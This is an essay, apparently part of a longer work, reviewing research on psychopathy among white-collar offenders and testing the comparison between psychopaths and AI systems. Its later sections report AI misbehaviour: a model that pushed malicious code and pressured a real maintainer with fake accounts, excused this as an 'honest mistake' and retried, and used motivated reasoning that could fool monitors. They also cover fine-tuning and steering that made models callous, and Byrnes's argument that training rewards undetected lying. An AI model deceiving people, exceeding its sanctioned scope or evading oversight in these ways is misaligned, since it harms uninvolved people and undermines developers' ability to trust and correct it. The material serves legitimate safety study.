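Blickle, Schlegel and colleagues (2006), in *Some Personality Correlates of Business White-Collar Crime*, studied more senior offenders. They invited 303 people in German prisons who had held high positions in business, and 76 of those who replied fit the study's definition of high-level white-collar criminals. These offenders had caused average losses of nearly $1.9 million. The researchers used a postal questionnaire to compare them with 150 working managers.

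The offenders placed more value on pleasure and material enjoyment, and they were more narcissistic. Surprisingly to the researchers, they were also more conscientious, meaning organised, persistent and hard-working. Blickle and colleagues suggest that conscientiousness helps people reach senior jobs and master the technical details, which may make a fraud seem unlikely to be discovered. Conscientiousness is very different from the impulsiveness and aimlessness that raise a PCL-R score.

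The offenders also showed less self-control, but the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for the tendency to give flattering answers. The test also seems closer to a test of honesty than of self-control, since participants read four stories in which they could cheat someone and chose whether to do it. In a separate group of managers, the results correlated at only 0.20 with a measure of past conduct such as physical aggression and substance abuse.

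People's tendency to flatter themselves separated the offenders from the honest managers better than any of the four traits did. Blickle and colleagues write that this tendency was stronger among the offenders, some of whom may have hoped for early release. But by the scoring the paper describes, its correlations suggest the tendency was weaker among them. Guessing that everyone was an honest manager would have been right 66% of the time. Knowing each person's sex and tendency to flatter themselves raised this to 79%, and adding all four traits raised it only to 84%.

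The study did not measure psychopathy. The researchers decided they could "safely" ignore it because an earlier study of people outside prison had found no link between psychopathy and white-collar crime. One study of that kind is weak evidence for leaving out the trait that many people would expect to matter most.

Even narcissism may not distinguish offenders reliably. In *Biopsychosocial Factors That Discriminate Between White Collar Offenders and Business Professionals*, Zukowski (2015) compared 62 offenders with 121 professionals and found the offenders less narcissistic. In *Economic Crime*, Alalehto (2003) interviewed 128 Swedish businessmen about their colleagues instead of using self-reports. The businessmen tended to describe the offenders as outgoing, controlling and calculating, or as disagreeable or neurotic. But they may have remembered a colleague as calculating because they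 had since learned that he was a criminal.

### White-collar offenders and other prisoners

Comparing white-collar offenders with other prisoners removes some of the effects of imprisonment. In *The Psychological Profile of White-collar Offenders*, Ragatz, Fremouw and Baker (2012) gave the PPI to three groups in a minimum-security federal prison: 39 people who had committed only white-collar crimes, 88 who had also committed other crimes, and 86 with no white-collar offence.

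Both white-collar groups scored higher than the other prisoners on Social Potency, the belief that one can influence and persuade people. Those with mixed records also scored higher than the other prisoners on Machiavellian Egocentricity, which measures selfishness and callousness in dealing with people. The three groups did not differ significantly on Coldheartedness, on the broader factors of fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity, or on total score.

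The offenders who had committed only white-collar crimes also had the least criminal lifestyles, even when the researchers left out arrests. Walters and Geyer (2004), in *Criminal Thinking and Identity in Male White-Collar Offenders*, had found the same pattern and reported that such men identified less with other criminals. These offenders thought themselves persuasive and had led more settled lives, but their PPI scores did not show that they felt less for other people, or were less impulsive, than other prisoners.

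About 90% of the prisoners in the comparison group were in prison for drug offences, however, so the results may not apply to thieves or violent men. All the participants had applied for a drug treatment programme that could shorten their sentences by a year, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their problems. The researchers excluded 9 of the 48 offenders who had committed only white-collar crimes, and 4 of the other 178 prisoners, because their answers were invalid. Ragatz and colleagues took this as a sign that the white-collar group exaggerated more. Excluding nearly a fifth of that group may have removed some of its most manipulative members.

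Boduszek, Debowska and colleagues (2018), in *Psychopathic Personality Traits Scale (PPTS)*, gave 743 women and men in four Pennsylvania prisons a short questionnaire and a checklist of crimes. The 62 who reported white-collar crimes scored higher on manipulation and on lack of emotional response to others. Each extra point on the five-point scale for lack of emotional response was associated with 24% higher odds of having committed a white-collar crime, so someone with the maximum score had about three times the odds of someone with zero. None of the other seven types of crime, including homicide and property crime, was related to this scale.

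That could mean that guilt restrains people from fraud more than from violence. This is plausible, since a fraudster usually has months to think about the victim, and it would help explain why callousness added so little to predictions of violence after release. But the result was barely statistically significant in a study that tested 32 combinations of trait and crime, and the researchers had not expected it. The prisoners' answers to the crime checklist were also not very believable, since 85 of the 743 reported serial killing.

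Boduszek and colleagues also describe their earlier research with Polish prisoners, which fits the theory less well. In that research, white-collar and property offenders were most likely to belong to a group that scored high on manipulation but low on everything else, including lack of feeling.

### Fraudsters who met their victims

In many white-collar crimes, the offender falsifies accounts or tax returns and may never speak to a victim. Wang and colleagues instead recruited 34 prisoners who had defrauded people face to face, mostly through business contracts, and compared them with 31 people of similar age, education and intelligence from the community.

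The fraudsters recognised frightened and surprised faces more accurately than the comparison group did, and happy faces less accurately. Noticing alarm can help a fraudster tell when a victim is becoming suspicious. The fraudsters also reported taking other people's point of view more often than the comparison group did, and feeling about as much sympathy for people in trouble.

Wang and colleagues had expected the fraudsters to be more psychopathic, and their abstract describes them as less so. Their scores on a short form of the PPI show a more mixed pattern:

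| Scale | Fraudsters | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Coldheartedness | 21.9 | 16.7 |
| Carefree Nonplanfulness (lack of planning) | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| Fearlessness | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Impulsive Nonconformity | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Total | 133.3 | 133.6 |

The gap in Coldheartedness is about one standard deviation. That would be strong evidence of missing guilt if the scale worked, but it may not have, perhaps because of a mistake in translation or scoring. In the comparison group, people with higher Coldheartedness scores reported making much more effort to cheer others up (a correlation of 0.69), the opposite of what one would expect from cold people.

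The fraudsters also claimed to manipulate other people's feelings less than the comparison group did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fraudsters were pretending to be better than they are. A police officer was outside the door, and prisoners of any character might do the same in that situation.

### Personality or governance

Psychologists and fraud examiners disagree over whether companies should worry more about the people they trust or about the checks on them. The study of six chief executives mentioned in the last section supports worrying more about the checks. Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring examined the heads of Enron, WorldCom, Tyco, Lehman Brothers, Parmalat and Arcandor, five of whom had been convicted. According to WU Vienna, all six showed Machiavellian tendencies and two had strong narcissistic traits, but the researchers found no signs of "dark" behaviour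 in childhood or adolescence.

The companies shared poor internal oversight, badly designed incentives, a lack of rules of conduct and strong pressure on top managers to conform. Stahl and colleagues concluded that the wrongdoing was partly systemic. They think weak controls let an executive act on his worse tendencies, and that he then weakens the controls further.

Six notorious cases cannot establish how much the controls contributed. Many companies probably have poor oversight and badly designed bonuses without committing fraud, and flaws are easier to find after a collapse. The lack of childhood problems also lowers the PCL-R score directly, because two of the 20 items concern behaviour in youth. An executive with no such history can score up to four points lower, regardless of how he feels about the investors he cheated.

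*The Corporation as Psychopath* (2026), a blog post, recounts how the camera maker Olympus concealed $1.7 billion in losses for nearly 20 years, under several chief executives. That makes the fraud harder to blame on one bad leader. Each executive may have been dishonest, but it is more likely that the organisation gave each new leader strong reasons to keep the secret than that they all had the same rare personality.

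Perri and Brody put more weight on the offender. They describe affinity fraudsters as predatory and reject the idea that all fraud offenders have the same profile. *Fraud and corporate psychopaths* (2024) goes further, arguing that counter-fraud specialists should consider offenders' personalities again. It claims that psychopaths are a dominant force at the top of financial organisations, but the workplace research does not support this. It also concedes that the link with fraud needs more empirical study.

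The best argument for looking at personality is practical. Strategic Finance's *Do dark personalities lurk in your company* points out that senior managers can get round internal controls, so a board that relies on those controls may be relying on the people it needs to check. Auditors also have to consider management's attitude to fraud, but *Auditor Perceptions of Client Narcissism as a Fraud Attitude Risk Factor* notes that auditing standards offer little guidance on which signs to look for. If an executive is arrogant and bullies the finance staff, auditors may have good reason to test more transactions.

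Finding an employee high in psychopathy would be a poor reason for an auditor to do fewer tests elsewhere. Suppose 1% of the people with access to a company's money are high in psychopathy and are ten times as likely as their colleagues to steal it. They would still commit only about 9% of the thefts. They might account for a larger share of the money stolen, but nobody has measured this. An auditor who confirms balances directly with the bank can catch thieves whether or not they are psychopathic.

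Dote-Pardo, Severino-González and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime*, reviewed 107 studies and concluded that weak governance amplifies the psychological causes of misconduct, while strong monitoring reduces their effect. The causes studied most often included psychopathy, narcissism and the excuses people make to themselves, such as "everyone does it" or "I'll pay it back". Someone who feels no guilt has little need for such excuses, so offenders who rely on them probably have a conscience that they have managed to quiet.

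### Who gets caught and who had the chance

All these comparisons include only people who were caught. As in the follow-up of released prisoners, the studies will understate the importance of missing guilt if callous offenders are better at avoiding arrest. This bias could be larger here because fraud leaves less trace than assault. But callous people may also take more risks and get caught sooner, in which case the studies will overstate the importance of missing guilt. A criminal record is the best guide to reoffending, but it would not have identified most of these people in advance, since only 5 of Wang's 34 fraudsters had a previous conviction.

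A conviction can also change the scores. The offenders in Blickle's study had spent an average of nearly two years in prison, long enough to affect how people describe their own reliability or enjoyment of life. Ratings by others are just as open to bias, since a PCL-R rater who knows that a man deceived thousands of investors will find it hard not to give him points for lying and manipulation.

Some apparent differences in character between white-collar and other offenders may be due to opportunity. Embezzling from a company requires access to its money, and people usually get that access by being educated, persistent and good with others. When white-collar prisoners are more persuasive or better organised than drug offenders, the reason may be the jobs they held before offending. A fairer comparison would match each offender with an honest colleague who had the same access and chance of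 escaping notice. Better still, researchers could measure guilt and impulsivity in people starting such jobs and follow them for years, but because fraud is rare, they would need many thousands of participants.

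## Arguments for and against comparing AI systems to psychopaths

Some AI systems write fluently about guilt and sympathy but, as far as anyone can tell, feel neither. People already rely on these systems for advice and increasingly delegate decisions and tasks to them, so several writers have used psychopaths as a model of how the systems might behave. If the comparison is sound, the evidence on prisoners, managers and fraudsters should help show how far to trust such systems and which controls would work on them.

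### What the two are supposed to share

Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, makes the comparison most carefully. She begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal and diagnosed psychopath, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and imagination. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of writing, so it too has learned about emotions only from words.

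Nerantzi argues that AI agents and psychopaths both lack moral emotions and are both good at finding means to their ends. She defines AI agents as systems built to choose whichever action best achieves a goal. The psychopaths she has in mind are the "subclinical" or "successful" kind, who score high on Factor 1 but only slightly above average on Factor 2, which makes them callous and manipulative without being erratic or violent. She likens both to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish person of economic theory. She does not mean the comparison with psychopaths literally, because AI systems are not human, there is too little evidence that they are conscious or can feel pain, and they pursue goals that somebody else has set.

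Little of the evidence on psychopathy concerns people who patiently pursue their own interests without guilt. Most of it comes from prisoners, who tend to be impulsive and are often bad at pursuing even their own interests. For the claim that subclinical psychopaths often succeed in business, Nerantzi relies partly on Babiak's study, in which only eight people scored above the usual threshold. She also cites James Blair's work as showing that psychopaths treat moral wrongs as breaches of convention, although his patients tended to make the opposite mistake and treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs. Her AI agent resembles the patient, guiltless player of game theory more than any group psychologists have studied, so the theory of repeated games is a better guide to it than the prison studies are.

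The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had raised a related worry in 2010. Robots have no feelings, so programmers can at most give them rules to follow, and he thought such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous because they would lack full moral agency. The comparison is odd, since psychopathic people are known for breaking rules, whereas such a robot might do harm by following a rule when it should make an exception.

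Coeckelbergh suggested building robots that learn to appear emotional and moral. He found this less objectionable than it sounds, because human morality also relies on appearances. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues instead that an AI system's display of empathy would be as hollow as a psychopath's, because only real feeling makes empathy last. The evidence on surface acting by managers gives this worry some support, since a good display can win trust whether or not the feeling is real.

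### Responsibility without feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient: they cannot feel pleasure or pain. Her title refers to imaginary beings that act exactly as moral people do but have no experiences. In her view, a moral agent has to respond to reasons. If a robot carries someone's shopping, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no desires and doesn't know what an ache feels like. It is following an instruction, which is only a substitute for morality. For example, a machine instructed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children.

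Véliz thinks psychopaths are intelligent but cannot appreciate morality, so greater intelligence alone would not make an algorithm a moral agent. But psychopaths are also sentient, which threatens her argument that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they lack sentience. She replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. She adds that psychopaths may be less sentient than other people, because the more callous ones tend to tolerate more pain. This last point is weak, since people who tolerate pain still know what it is. Her wider argument also takes the sentimentalist side in the dispute between Nichols and Kennett, which the evidence on psychopathy has not settled.

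Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people can only program it differently. Current language models change their answers when a user makes a good argument, so her claim now depends on whether this counts as responding to a reason. Her practical point does not depend on the answer. If courts and customers blame the machine, the people who designed and deployed it may escape blame. In Annette Baier's terms, we could rely on the machine but would have to trust those people.

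Nerantzi uses the comparison to test whether our views on responsibility are consistent. Criminal courts hold psychopaths responsible because psychopaths know what they are doing and can choose otherwise. Most scholars deny that AI agents could be responsible, often partly because these agents lack moral emotions. Anyone who gives that reason should either consider excusing psychopaths too or, if they think psychopaths are rightly in prison, drop that objection to holding AI agents responsible. Nerantzi does not choose between these positions, and she accepts that other differences could justify treating psychopaths and AI agents differently. The obvious one is suffering, because prison is unpleasant even for a person who feels no guilt.

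### Giving machines something to lose

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) focus more on preventing harm than on assigning blame for it. They argue that designers of "empathic" machines have concentrated on cognitive empathy and neglected affective empathy, and that making such machines more capable could simply make them more capable sociopaths.

Their remedy is to make machines vulnerable. One of the group, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had outlined the idea with Kingson Man in 2019. Crable explains how it might work in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California. The machine would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says an empathic AI must plan as if harm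 to others were happening to itself. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) similarly proposes that robots that can break down and "die" might come to care for others by extending their concern for themselves.

But psychopathic people are already vulnerable and mortal, and this does not make them care about anyone else. Suppose an agent tries to maximise

U = own condition + *w* × other people's condition

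where *w* is the weight it gives to others. A psychopathic person cares about the first term and has a *w* near zero. A machine with no stake in its own survival lacks even the first term. If engineers gave it a "health" to protect but failed to raise *w*, they would make it more like a psychopath. Damasio's proposal includes both parts, but raising *w* is the harder one, because the machine would have to recognise correctly what counts as harm.

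A machine that really felt its own condition might also suffer. *Artificial consciousness* describes a proposal to halt research on conscious machines until 2050 because of this risk. It also describes attempts to work out whether a machine could be conscious without suffering.

### Byrnes's argument for a ruthless agent

In a February blog post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) expects future "brain-like" artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever that is useful, and to be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. The system he has in mind would plan ahead and learn by reinforcement, a training method that rewards a system for the results of its actions.

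Byrnes argues that an AI that could found a company and run it for years would not be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He sees only two explanations as viable in practice. One is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled human would do and does that. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system has goals for the future and searches for actions that will achieve them.

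A search of this kind selects whatever works, so even a harmless goal can have ruthless results. A system with the goal of making someone happy might drug that person by force. A rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught, because training penalizes only the lies that trainers detect. Suppose a lie gains a system one point in training, but the system loses five points whenever the trainers detect the lie. If they detect 30% of its lies, the average penalty is 1.5 points per lie, so lying lowers its score. The system can then stop lying and gain nothing, or learn to lie so well that they detect only 10%. The average penalty would then be half a point, leaving a net gain of half a point per lie, so the training rewards better lying over honesty.

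People also pursue goals, but most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which evolved in the brain and which nobody yet knows how to program into a machine. In a follow-up, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers giving an AI two rewards modelled on these instincts. One is for other people's pleasure, which by itself might lead the AI to put everyone on a heroin drip. The other is for their approval, which in humans develops into pride in being honest and helpful.

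Byrnes's main doubt about the approval reward is whether it keeps people honest only when they might get caught, which is also the central question about guilt. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. If people's honesty depends on at least a slim chance of discovery, it might not survive in a system clever enough to remove that chance. But people also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, even though neither will report them to anyone. Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue with himself and does not fully resolve the question.

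He exempts current language models from the prediction. In his view, nearly all their abilities come from imitating human writing, and most humans are not ruthless. He doesn't expect this to last, because he thinks going far beyond human knowledge requires consequentialism, whether in a modified language model or a new kind of AI.

Readers disputed this step in the comments. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so Byrnes should be less sure that their abilities come from imitation. Another thought it more likely than not that developers could keep AI systems "nice" by repeating character training as the systems continued to learn. Character training teaches a model to behave like a particular kind of person. Byrnes answered that a system inventing one new field after another would need some test of which ideas to keep. He thinks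 that test would, over time, shape the system more than anything it had learned from people.

In a further comment, a reader questioned whether planning has to lead to ruthlessness. A planner looks for the plan that scores highest on its own internal evaluation, which could in principle depend on learned concepts such as promise-keeping. The reader conceded that a powerful search might find plans that score highly on "promise-keeping" without keeping any promises.

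Byrnes is persuasive about what a search does with a badly specified goal, but he gives less support for his claim that imitation and consequentialism are the only routes to great ability. His main reason is that he would probably have heard of another. He says he would be confused if a company trained a system by reinforcement alone, with no human text, and it turned out not to be psychopathic, but he doesn't say that this would change his mind.

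### Testing the comparison point by point

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that a psychopathic person has blunted emotional machinery, while a language model has none. This difference affects how a remedy would work. A reminder might bring out a dormant feeling in a psychopathic person, as Meffert's brain scans suggested. It might also change what a language model does, but not by bringing out a feeling.

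**Self-interest.** Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI agents as calculating their own interest, which is hard to reconcile with her point that other people set an AI agent's goals. The AI that drugs people to make them happy is ruthless but not selfish, unlike a fraudster who wants the money for himself. Véliz discusses the argument that AI systems will protect themselves and acquire resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. From outside, that could look like selfishness. But we know roughly what a greedy person wants, and so what to offer or threaten, whereas with an AI agent we would have to find out.

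The comparison with prisoners is weakest on impulsivity. Impulsiveness helped to predict the prisoners' reoffending, but an agent that can carry out a plan over several years lacks it. Like the patient player in the repeated games, such an agent would have a reason to behave well while people could still catch and stop it, and would lose that reason once they could not. Years of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence of how it would act after that point.

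Crable observes that human sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves, while an AI has no fear of pain or death. She adds that threatening to shut it down might only encourage it to avoid detection. Véliz thinks that locking a robot in a cell would only be for show. She is right if the aim is to make the robot suffer for what it did, but a penalty can deter an agent simply by obstructing something it is pursuing. A large enough fine could deter a profit-maximising trading program, even though the program feels nothing. Nerantzi suggests studying economic penalties of this kind.

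Reputation could also restrain an AI agent if others refused to deal with it. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that humans and other AIs might learn to recognise ruthless systems and keep them from gaining power. Byrnes replied that a clever one would cooperate for as long as it benefited from doing so. He also expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, which would leave no honest ones to form a coalition.

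The sociopath Mealey describes can escape a bad reputation by moving to another town, but copies of an AI model share one reputation. Suppose that overseers detect 1% of betrayals and that each of 500 copies betrays someone once. The chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the developer then withdraws or retrains every copy, a single detection has far worse consequences for the model than for a human cheat.

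This assumes that each betrayal has a separate chance of discovery. Copies of an AI system have the same abilities, so if one can deceive the overseers, the others probably can too. Byrnes adds that ruthless copies could cooperate if their goals did not refer to themselves, such as "this company should prosper" rather than "I should prosper". A firm that used one copy to audit another might have no independent check.

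Developers can investigate an AI system's intentions in ways that a parole board cannot investigate a prisoner's. They can repeat a situation thousands of times while changing one detail, read everything the system writes and examine its internal activity. A parole board cannot rerun a hearing to see whether the prisoner would have sounded sorry with nothing to gain. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that inspection would make it much harder for an AI than for a person to fake good character. Byrnes objected that a capable system may recognise a test, and that using the results of inspection in training may teach it to hide its thoughts. He also thinks that a developer who found a scheming system and started again would only get another one. That may be true, but the developer could still decide not to release a scheming system.

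### Could a machine have a kind character without guilt?

One argument against the comparison is that people need guilt to restrain desires that conflict with their promises, such as wanting a client's money. A language model has no obvious desire for money or revenge to restrain. It has learned from writing in which people apologise, return lost wallets and keep their word even when it is against their interests, and its developers then train it to act as an honest and considerate character. Such a model might keep an agreement from something like habit. Habit also keeps many employees honest, and people don't usually ask how guilty those employees would feel if they were dishonest.

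*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that training on examples of good behaviour helps. Models whose training text included invented accounts of AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations scored lower on psychopathy and Machiavellianism than models trained without them. The paper suggests that the effect on general personality may be fairly narrow. A model's answers to a personality questionnaire are also weak evidence of what it would do if trusted with someone's bank details.

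Human writing also includes many swindlers, and a model that can imitate a kind person can imitate them too. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) examines whether a small amount of further training can bring out such traits. Rewarding a model for results could also give it the conflicting goals that it lacked at the start. A model's character can change faster than a human psychopath's, which makes trust harder. A lender who has dealt with a borrower for ten years knows something about the person who will repay the next loan, but a developer can retrain a model overnight, and the customer may not know that its character has changed.

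## Experiments and incidents: callous behaviour in language models

A few dozen training examples can change a language model's character, at least as measured by questionnaires. In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Roshni Lulla and colleagues measured psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism in 318 people. They then trained language models to express the same traits and checked whether the models' other answers shifted as the human results suggested they would.

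### Training models on questionnaire answers

The participants completed the Short Dark Triad, an empathy questionnaire, two risk-taking games and 20 moral dilemmas. They also played a game in which they could earn more by misleading another player. People with higher psychopathy scores reported less sympathy and more enjoyment of other people's suffering. Lying in the game and choices in the dilemmas did not improve predictions of psychopathy scores beyond those two measures. However, the empathy and psychopathy scores were both self-reported, so the link between them may only reflect people describing themselves consistently.

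Lulla and colleagues also concluded that lying for gain is a hallmark of narcissism. The evidence for this is weak, because their formula for narcissism predicted new cases slightly less accurately than guessing the average would.

For the second study, the researchers fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, meaning they trained the finished models a little further on a small set of examples. Each example paired a questionnaire item with the highest-scoring answer for the trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. The psychopathy set had 64, but the researchers had to drop 20 for the OpenAI models because those items broke the company's usage rules. They also trained other copies on the opposite answers, for a total of 56 fine-tuned models.

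| Measure | Original models | Models trained on psychopathy items |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, Short Dark Triad (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Accepting harm that brings too little benefit to justify it | 22% | 50% |
| Accepting harm that serves a greater good | 50% | 71% |
| Deceptive messages, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 |

The Short Dark Triad shares no items with the training sets, so the models were not repeating memorised answers. A general tendency to give extreme answers doesn't explain the personality scores either, because the scores of models trained on the opposite answers moved the other way.

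But the effect of the training was not specific to psychopathy. Models trained on the psychopathy items scored higher on Machiavellianism (3.96) than on psychopathy, and so did every other "dark" group. The models had probably learned from human writing what sort of character agrees with such statements, and then answered the other questions as that character would. This would also explain why they resembled the human participants. A novelist who has read about psychopaths could fill in the same questionnaires convincingly, but the answers would not be evidence about the novelist's own conscience.

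The fine-tuned models had also become poor at following ordinary instructions, because they had adapted to giving very short answers. The study therefore shows how easily fine-tuning changes a model's answers, but these models were too impaired to be trusted with a real task.

### Amplifying callousness from the inside

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed a model's internal activity without further training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. Researchers can then amplify a feature while the model is running and see how its answers change.

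To find suitable features, they had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, respond to 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. They chose the three features that best separated the two sets of responses. These features were labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

Amplifying all three raised the model's callousness score from 1.77 to 3.73 on a five-point scale, while its cognitive empathy score fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. This resembles the common view that psychopathic people understand other people's feelings but do not care about them, a view that the human evidence only partly supports. The model also became more willing to claim credit for a team's work and to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage.

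Berg and Lulla found no change in deception and suggest that safety training may have protected honesty better than kindness. Their evidence for this is thin. In the main deception test, the model advised another player which of two options to choose, and amplifying the features did not change its advice. But its advice also stayed the same when the researchers told it to be a deeply Machiavellian person, an instruction that pushed nearly every other antisocial score close to the maximum. It still recommended the same option when they swapped the two payoffs. Because the advice was the same after all three changes, the test can't show that the model stayed honest when the features were amplified.

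Some of the answers that did change look like deception, though the researchers didn't label them that way. The amplified model was more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it stood to benefit, which the researchers counted as exploitation. In one moral dilemma, it switched to accepting that someone should hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The fine-tuned models in the earlier study, some built on the same Llama model, did send more deceptive messages.

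Turning the features down made the model accept harm more often in the dilemmas and raised its callousness score slightly, so the features do not simply make the model more callous.

### Why an effect of 10.6 is not enormous

In the paper, the model rated its likely response to 12 short scenarios, such as a dispute at work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its average rating rose from 1.38 to 2.15 when the researchers amplified the features. They report this as a *d* of 10.62. By comparison, the *d* was 0.55 in Leistico and colleagues' meta-analysis of psychopathy and rule-breaking.

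The two numbers have little in common, because *d* divides a difference by the amount of variation around it. In human research, that is the variation between people. Berg and Lulla ran one model five times in each condition, so they divided by the variation between repeated runs, which was tiny:

*d* = (2.15 − 1.38) / √((0.05² + 0.09²)/2) ≈ 10.6

Suppose we measure one man's height five times barefoot and five times in shoes that add 3 cm. If each set of measurements has a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, the effect of the shoes has a *d* of 10. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so compared with other men he has gained about 0.4 standard deviations.

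A model's run-to-run variation also depends on a setting that controls how random its answers are, so reducing the randomness can make *d* larger even if the average answer stays the same. The instruction to be Machiavellian produced a *d* of 107 on the same scenarios, mainly because the answers hardly varied. The plain difference of 0.77 points on a five-point scale is more informative. It is a noticeable change in one model, but five more runs of that model would not show how other models behave.

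### When self-description and choices come apart

Berg and Lulla also tried an easier way to find features, searching the feature labels for words such as "Machiavellian". Amplifying these features raised the model's Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not make its answers to the 12 scenarios any darker.

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates it, so a feature labelled "narcissistic" may represent narcissism as a topic. Amplifying it could make the model mention narcissism when describing itself without changing what it recommends at work. The first method compared the responses of two characters, so it was more likely to find features that affect choices.

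That explanation is plausible, but the separation was less clean than the researchers suggest. The features found by label more than doubled the share of moral dilemmas in which the model accepted harm, about as much as the other features did. The researchers also chose how many features to amplify, and how strongly, partly by looking for a large effect on the 12 scenarios. They chose these settings using the first set of features, then applied them to the second.

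These answers are behaviour only in a loose sense, because the model rated what it would do in an imaginary situation. The test is closer to the dilemmas that Cima and colleagues gave to offenders than to the trust game. To learn whether a model's conduct matches its answers about itself, researchers have to give it a task.

### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, saw such a mismatch in July 2026 during cybersecurity exercises in which several models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

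XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that another developer warned that the code was malicious. The model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and then tried to add the malicious code again. The theory of psychopathy would predict an apology that serves only to get past an objection, but many people with ordinary consciences have also made such apologies. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

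AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the safeguards that accompany the company's generally released models were also switched off, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Under these conditions, the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic did not treat the conditions as an excuse and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

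During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the model.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue or, in separate runs, asked it directly about the situation.

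With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. But the additions did not change how often it attacked. Even with all 16, it went on to attack or prepare an attack in all 25 runs.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, whereas the information that would have given a considerate person a reason to stop had no visible effect. Prohibitions were less effective in the real test. XenoSpectrum reports that some of AISI's exercises mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried it anyway in 7 of 10 such runs.

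### Knowing without caring, or not thinking about it?

The models seem to know right from wrong but not care, as has been claimed of psychopaths. Another possible explanation is that a direct question makes the model consider whether anyone would be harmed, while the task may not. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. They suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. The models would then resemble the psychopathic offenders who seemed able to empathise when asked but did not do so by default.

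The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three models, all made by Anthropic.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them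 finish a task.

A white-collar offender's excuses suggest that the offender feels guilt and is trying to relieve it, but the same inference is unsafe for a language model. If training rewards finished tasks, and a model finishes more of them when it reasons that nobody will be hurt, it can learn to make the same excuses without feeling any guilt.

The excuses still make it harder for developers to monitor a model by reading what it writes. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor that checked what the model did, without relying on its account of why, would be harder to mislead this way.

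According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two investigations, models attacked less when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. A reminder about real people might therefore do more good at the start of a task than after hours of work on a plan.

### How newer models behaved

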